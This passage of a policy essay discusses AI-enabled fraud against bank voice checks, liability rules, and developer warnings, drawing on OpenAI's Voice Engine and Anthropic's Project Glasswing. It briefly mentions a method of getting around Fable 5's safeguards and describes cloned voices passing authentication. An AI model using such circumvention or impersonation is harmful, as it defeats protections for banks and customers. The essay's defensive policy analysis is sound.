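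Card networks gave petrol stations extra time because new pumps are expensive. They moved the stations' deadline from 2017 to 2020, according to American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction*.

Meanwhile, fraud grew in remote purchases, where chips don't help. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) estimates that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so the total rose by $0.4 billion. American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong* reports that shops and card networks disagree over whether chips pushed criminals online. Online shopping was already growing, and remote fraud had started to rise before most shops had chip readers.

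Later figures for debit cards are less favorable than Visa's. Hayashi found that on networks that traditionally require a PIN, counterfeit fraud fell from 3.2 cents per $100 in 2015 to 1.7 cents in 2021. On networks that traditionally relied on signatures, such as Visa and Mastercard, it dipped and then returned to 9.1 cents, almost exactly its 2015 level. One possible reason is that criminals make counterfeits with deliberately damaged chips, so that the card reader falls back on the older check, the magnetic stripe. A bank that replaces voice authentication but keeps it as a backup would have the same problem.

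Customers also ended up paying more. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* gives these shares of debit card fraud losses, which include online fraud:

| Who bore the loss | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Shops | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Banks that issued the cards | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Cardholders | under 1.8% | 21.8% |

The 2015 rule didn't change cardholders' liability, so it can't directly explain their larger share. Hayashi suggests that customers may have reported fraud later, or banks may have made refunds harder to get, but doesn't know which.

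A similar rule for voice checks could set a date after which a bank that confirms large payments by voice alone bears the whole loss. A bank that had upgraded could recover part of its remaining losses from developers that sell voice cloning without a consent check. The card networks had advantages a government would lack. Every shop and bank had already agreed to their rules, and a well-tested replacement had been used in Europe for years.

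### A rule that changes with the technology

De Chiara and colleagues modelled how the best rule can change as AI improves. In their model, an expert, such as a doctor, asks an AI system whether a risky treatment is safe. The system sometimes hallucinates, giving a confident answer based on false information. The developer can pay to make it more accurate, but the doctor can't see whether it has. The doctor can pay to check the answer, which exposes some hallucinations.

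If the doctor is liable for harm to patients, the doctor checks as often as is best for society. But the AI developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it owes nothing and can't charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see. If the developer is liable, it spends on accuracy, but the doctor often checks too little. Making the doctor liable can therefore be the better rule only while checking is worthwhile. Once the system is accurate enough that checking wastes money, the developer should be liable, because that is the only way to get further improvement.

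In De Chiara and colleagues' illustrative example, a liable doctor would check whenever the system's starting accuracy was between about 14% and 89%. Making the developer liable becomes the better rule at some point before 89%. They also considered making the developer pay only if the doctor had checked. That rule leads to too much checking at first. Later, when nobody needs to check, the developer is no longer liable and stops improving the system.

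Unlike the doctor, a bank isn't using the thief's model, and it loses money when that model works well. Progress in AI also seems to move the best rule in the opposite direction from the doctor's case. The developer's $1 million safeguard would save our 100 banks $200 million before any good replacement for voice checks exists, $40 million after they have replaced their checks, and $4 million after thieves have open-weight substitutes. On these figures, the developer's share should be largest in the months after the release and shrink as banks have time to upgrade and copies of the technology spread.

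The economist Mario Rizzo would object that nobody can know such figures. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of his work, reports his view that constant technological change makes it impossible for courts to identify the cheaper cost avoider. He would use strict liability instead. In our example, that could mean making the developer pay for everything, which was the worst rule in the table.

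Dividing the losses roughly takes less knowledge than Rizzo fears. If the developer bore a third of them, both sides would take their precautions whether the safeguard removed 20% of the remaining fraud or 2%. But if it removed only 2%, the developer would pay about $65 million for fraud it could do almost nothing to stop, and it might withdraw the voice feature from honest users too.

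## Should developers warn defenders or give them early access?

Fraud losses are smaller if banks learn what a model can do before fraudsters can use it, however the law divides those losses. The developer usually knows first, and it can warn the firms whose checks the model will defeat (advance notice) or let some of them use the model before anyone else (staged access). People who find flaws in software have faced a similar choice for decades, and many now follow a common routine.

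### How researchers report a software flaw

Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw that would let thieves into a widely used program. Publishing it at once would alert thieves as well as users, but keeping quiet would leave users exposed to the next person who finds it. So the researcher privately tells the program's maintainer, who confirms the flaw and writes a corrected version, called a patch. The researcher publishes the details after users have installed the patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's security work, gives the usual timetable, in which researchers publish 90 days after discovering the flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline keeps maintainers from putting off the patch.

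One flaw that Anthropic's model found was in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library used by billions of devices. Among other things, the library verifies the certificates that websites use to prove who they are. The model worked out how to forge a certificate, so a criminal could have run a copy of a bank's website that looked legitimate. The flaw now has a patch, and because certificates themselves are still sound, the devices only need an update.

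### Why a broken check is harder to fix

A bank's voice check can fail even though its software still correctly measures how closely two voices match, because a match no longer shows that the customer is on the line. A patch can't fix this, so the bank has to replace the whole check.

A warning about voice checks would also have to reach far more people, because no single team can repair them for everybody, as one team could with wolfSSL. It would have to reach the vendors, the thousands of banks, brokers and insurers that buy from them, and firms that, like Fideuram, rely on somebody recognising a familiar voice.

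A warning about an unreleased model is less dangerous to spread than details of a software flaw. A thief may be able to use an unpatched flaw the day he learns of it, but if he learns that an unreleased model beats a particular voice check, he can't do much until the release, unless a tool already on sale does nearly as well.

Unlike a researcher, who can't stop others from finding the same flaw, a developer chooses its release date and can hold back the feature that causes the problem. It also has a reason not to test for such problems, because a test showing that its model beats banks' verification checks could become evidence against it in court.

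### OpenAI warns the banks

In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that could copy a voice from a 15-second recording. In November 2023 the company began selling speech in six preset voices (OpenAI, 2024), and around the same time it let a few partners test custom ones. On 29 March 2024 it announced that it would not yet release custom voices widely. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) listed steps society should take to prepare, and the first was to phase out voice authentication for bank accounts.

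The partners had to get explicit consent from anyone whose voice they copied and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI put a hidden mark in the audio and monitored how partners used the model. It also thought any wide release should include a check that the speaker had knowingly agreed and a list of prominent people whose voices nobody could copy.

This was both a warning and staged access, but the access went to the wrong organisations for defence. The partners OpenAI named were an education company, a video translation company, a maker of tools for health workers, the maker of an app for people who can't speak, and a hospital group. None was a bank or a vendor of voice checks, so as far as the announcement shows, nobody who ran voice checks got to test them against the model.

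The warning was also late. Holding back Voice Engine kept it from fraudsters, but they already had other tools. More than a year earlier, a journalist had got into a Lloyds account with a voice product that anyone could buy. Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, the call-security firm Pindrop had published research on synthetic voices. According to CX Today's *OpenAI Warns Businesses to Phase Out Voice-Based Authentication*, scammers were already using synthetic voices with automation to get past authentication in automated phone systems, and fraudsters had used cloned voices to change customers' email and home addresses.

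At least one voice-biometrics vendor publicly disagreed with the advice. Vendors have a commercial interest in voice matching, but they can fairly argue, as the banks in the journalists' tests did, that it is still better than security questions. A bank could also keep voice matching and add a second factor, such as a code sent to the customer's phone.

OpenAI also had an interest in giving the warning, since publicly calling a product too convincing to release is good advertising. Biometric Update noted that the company had issued similar warnings about its facial recognition software and its video model, Sora.

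### What the banks did

Many banks seem to have done little, at least in public. Santander and Halifax were still using voice checks later in 2024, when a BBC reporter got past both with a cloned voice. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington on 22 July 2025 he was terrified some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint. He predicted a fraud crisis "very soon". Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI fraud crisis 'very soon'* quotes him as saying "some bad actor is going to release it", though capable voice-cloning tools had been on sale for more than two years.

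Some suppliers were still introducing voice authentication. In August 2026 Microsoft, one of OpenAI's earliest big investors, announced it for its call-centre software. In *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), Microsoft promised that the feature would reduce fraud and staff costs, and set general availability for 15 September. A second notice a day later described only a public preview, from 31 August. One-time passwords, which would make a cloned voice much less useful, are optional. In both notices Microsoft tells customers that they don't need to do anything, and neither mentions cloned voices.

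There seems to be no public count of the banks that have dropped voice checks since 2024, so some may have done so quietly. But a warning like OpenAI's was easy to ignore. It included no date, success rates or list of vulnerable products. No supervisor backed it, and banks that ignored it suffered no visible loss. By contrast, a software maintainer who gets a private report knows exactly what is wrong and that the details will be public in 90 days.

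### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a more organised approach in April 2026. Its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it first to people who defend software. The programme's web page, *Project Glasswing*, lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

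By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. The fraudster's method was close to the Fideuram method, which suggests that early access could help a bank catch impostors as well as fix its software.

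Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. It had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, relays a total of 1,596 flaws of all severities disclosed across 281 projects.

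The security expert Bruce Schneier objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic replies that the 90-day window had barely begun. Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Outside firms and Anthropic itself had checked 1,752 of the open-source findings and confirmed 1,587 as real, which is fair evidence that the flaws exist but not that only Mythos could have found them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, takes a middle view, finding a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear gain in finding them.

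### Who got in, and who had to wait

Other big American banks soon joined. The Star's *Wall Street banks try out Anthropic’s Mythos as US urges testing* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials were encouraging them to use the model. S&P Global (2026) adds that Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and BNY confirmed on earnings calls that they had it, while euro-zone banks still had no access on 8 May. British banks were supposed to get it in April, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026), but in May the Bank of England wouldn't say whether any had.

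| 2026 | Who could use a Mythos-class model | Who couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | about 50 partners, with JPMorganChase the only named bank | everyone else |
| 8 May | also Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and BNY | euro-zone banks |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | euro-zone banks |
| 9 June | the public, with cybersecurity requests going to a weaker model; partners without that limit | euro-zone banks, for the unlimited version |
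| 12 June | some early testers, who kept the April version | nearly everyone else |
| 1 July | the public again, and approved organisations for the unlimited version | euro-zone banks, for the unlimited version |
| September | also ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | |

According to The Next Web, Germany's central bank called on the EU in late April to demand access to the model, arguing that banks couldn't realistically test themselves against an attacker who had it unless they had it too. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank (ECB) told banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey chairs, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026).

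Some of the excluded banks got help indirectly. ING, the largest Dutch bank, told S&P Global that it was working with vendors inside the programme to set up temporary protections, and UBS described something similar. This suggests that a developer can reach many banks by telling a few of their suppliers.

For about six weeks, a nondisclosure agreement kept the programme's findings from smaller American banks outside it. A community bank running the same software as JPMorganChase couldn't formally learn what JPMorganChase had found in it. Anthropic lifted the restriction in May, as a congressman published a letter demanding that it do so, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*.

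### Nine weeks to general release

Defenders had a head start of only 63 days between the start of Project Glasswing and the public release of a model of the same class. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its new safeguards as robust enough. At that point, a maintainer who had received a report on the programme's first day would still have had almost four weeks left before the report's publication.

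The safeguards made releasing Fable 5 less reckless. When a separate system detects a request about hacking, an older model answers it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks with the safeguards on, in tests that didn't try to evade them. The other new safeguards cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic described no new safeguards against impersonation or forged documents, perhaps because it saw no comparable leap in the model's abilities there.

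Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the unlimited version, for every customer. It believed officials were reacting to a narrow method of getting around the safeguards, and said other public models could find everything the method revealed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the April version, while the order cut off ENISA.

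The order lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, after negotiations described in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The delay was three months counted from June, as in Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), and five months counted from the start of Glasswing.

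### The adaptation buffer

This kind of preparation has to happen during what Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner notes that the cost of building the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any particular level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Restrictions can therefore slow the spread of a particular skill but can't stop it for long without becoming very intrusive.

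A bank's check is a fixed target in this sense. Once an expensive model can beat it, cheaper models will follow, and eventually one that runs on a laptop, so the useful question is what the bank does in the meantime. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case a year before Toner. It argued that controlling which systems people build and how they spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses as well as bad ones.

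To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay wide availability a little, for instance by keeping the newest models off the open market, or that researchers predict a capability earlier so that defenders can start sooner. Earlier prediction should suit verification well, because a tester can run the new model against the check and count how often it passes. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short if several new threats arrive together, and that somebody may find a technique that suddenly improves models people have already downloaded.

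### Three months against a year

Two estimates from late 2026 give a rough length for the buffer. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimates a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

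How long a bank needs to replace a verification check is harder to find out, but other security changes give an idea. American card networks gave shops and banks three to four years to switch to chips. The EU gave payment firms 18 months to prepare for stronger customer authentication, required from September 2019, and British regulators then extended the deadline for online card payments to March 2022. In July 2026 the ECB gave euro-zone banks until 31 October just to write plans against AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Canepa's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. Twelve months to replace a voice check therefore looks optimistic for a large bank.

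Suppose a bank does manage it in twelve months. If it learns of the danger on the day a model is released, fraudsters will have a free, unrestricted equivalent of that model for about nine months before the new check is ready by Raschka's estimate, or five to six months by Epoch AI's. A warning 90 days before release would cut those periods to about six months and two to three months.

A bank can still do a lot in 90 days. Within days, it can lower the amount a caller can move after a voice match, and within weeks it can add a call-back for new recipients. These measures annoy customers and take staff time, but they stop the largest thefts while the bank buys a better system.

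Neither estimate measures the ability to fake a voice, a face or a document, and for some fakes the buffer has already run out. The two free models that passed reCAPTCHA in 2026 used designs that researchers had published by 2023. Advance notice is more useful for abilities that are still to come, such as an AI agent's ability to hold a long, natural telephone conversation with bank staff while pretending to be a customer.

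### Does any law require a warning?

No AI law in California, New York or the EU requires a developer to warn a firm that doesn't use its model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to dealing with fraud. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model that includes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Catastrophic risk can include theft by deception, but only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The €95 million fraud at Fideuram was roughly a tenth of that amount, and it was run by people. A bank can read the published report, but the developer doesn't have to publish it before release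 day or test its model against anyone's verification checks.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state. The office that will oversee the Act is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Officials could therefore easily pass what they learn on to banks, although the Act doesn't require them to.

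The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products, such as a vendor that uses it to read passports. It doesn't require them to inform a vendor whose passport check the model defeats. Developers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The code of practice that many of them follow names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Fraud might sometimes count as harmful manipulation, but developers would still report it to officials, not to banks.

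The law on software flaws is stricter. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to report a flaw in its own product within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, and to inform affected users. These duties were set to start in September 2026. They arguably cover a vendor that learns thieves are getting past its voice check, but not the developer of the model the thieves use.

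### What a scheme for verification firms could look like

A workable scheme would test new models before release against the checks that firms use. An independent laboratory should run the tests, because developers have a reason not to look for failures and vendors have a reason to dispute the results. There is a precedent at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has for years compared face-recognition software submitted by vendors. Vendors would deposit a copy of a voice, document or face check at its usual settings, and the laboratory would try to pass it with the new model and with the best tool already on sale.

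The results need a threshold, or banks would get a warning with every release. The threshold could be based on the average cost of a successful fake, which is c divided by p in the deterrence inequality. Suppose the best existing tool costs $5 an attempt and passes 10% of the time, so a success costs $50. If a new model costs $1 an attempt and passes 30% of the time, a success costs $3.33, and developers should warn banks. If the new model costs $4 and passes 10% of the time, a success costs $40, and a warning would add little. A rule could require notice whenever the cost per success falls by more than half.

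| Time | Who is told | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days before release | vendors whose checks failed | full results, and supervised use of the model to improve their product |
| 60 days before release | financial supervisors and banks' information-sharing groups | which kind of check is at risk and by how much, without vendors' names |
| release day | the public | which kind of check is weaker, and what to do instead |

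Vendors would get access first because each serves many banks. They also need to use the model itself, since a detector generally has to be trained on the new fakes before it can catch them. Letting defenders use a capability before attackers can is sometimes called differential access. Vendors would get the kind of early access that OpenAI gave a video translation company and an education company in 2023.

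The developer should pay for the tests, since it earns the revenue from the release and no bank can order the tests itself. Suppose each test costs $500,000, and a release that beats a common voice check costs each of 100 banks $400,000 a month in extra fraud. Lowering their limits would cut that fraud by three-quarters but takes a month. With notice, the banks could lower the limits before the release and save $300,000 each in the first month, or $30 million in all. The tests would then pay for themselves if one tested release in sixty had such an effect. Banks would still pay to replace their own checks, which gives them a reason to choose good ones.

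Developers would need some legal protection for the results, or they would have a strong reason not to take part. A bank that received a notice and did nothing would also find it harder to blame the developer later. The notice could not stop a release, so a developer could go ahead on day 90 even if half the banks had done nothing, just as a researcher can publish a flaw that a maintainer has ignored.

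### Leaks, favourites, delays and rivals

A secret that hundreds of people know will leak, but for the reasons given above, a leak before release would usually help fraudsters less than a leaked software flaw would. The greater risk is probably to the developer, whose rivals would learn what it was about to launch. The laboratory could reduce this risk by describing results without naming the developer, but there are only a handful of leading companies, so people would often guess which one it was.

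Favouritism is a more serious problem, and Glasswing shows how easily it happens even with good intentions. Anthropic sensibly chose partners whose software many others depend on, but euro-zone banks still went without the model for months after their American competitors got it. Access also depended on one government, which could cut it off in an evening.

Warning only some defenders that a verification method will fail can leave the others worse off. A Glasswing partner that fixes shared software helps everyone who uses it, but when one bank replaces its voice check, thieves can move to another bank. Suppose thieves spread their attempts evenly over 100 banks, and ten of those banks are warned and replace their checks. If the total number of attempts stays the same, each of the other 90 banks will face about 11% more. Developers should therefore notify supervisors and whole information-sharing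 groups, even though this makes the warning harder to keep secret. Small firms and families without a verification department would still hear only on release day.

The objection about delay comes mostly from honest users. OpenAI's hospital partner used Voice Engine to give a young patient with a brain tumour her voice back, from a video she had made for a school project. Every month without a general release kept the tool from other patients. But giving defenders notice doesn't have to delay a release, because developers already spend weeks testing a finished model, and the bank tests could run at the same time. If those tests take longer, the developer could release the rest of the model on time and limit the risky feature to verified users.

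Finally, rivals may not wait, a concern Altman himself raised in 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. A developer that holds back a feature loses customers to one that doesn't, and the banks may get little in return, as happened with Voice Engine. This is a strong argument against relying on restraint but a weak one against warnings, because a bank that has replaced its verification check is safer whichever company releases the next model. If a developer refuses to take part but releases open-weight models, the laboratory could still download them on the day they appear and test them.
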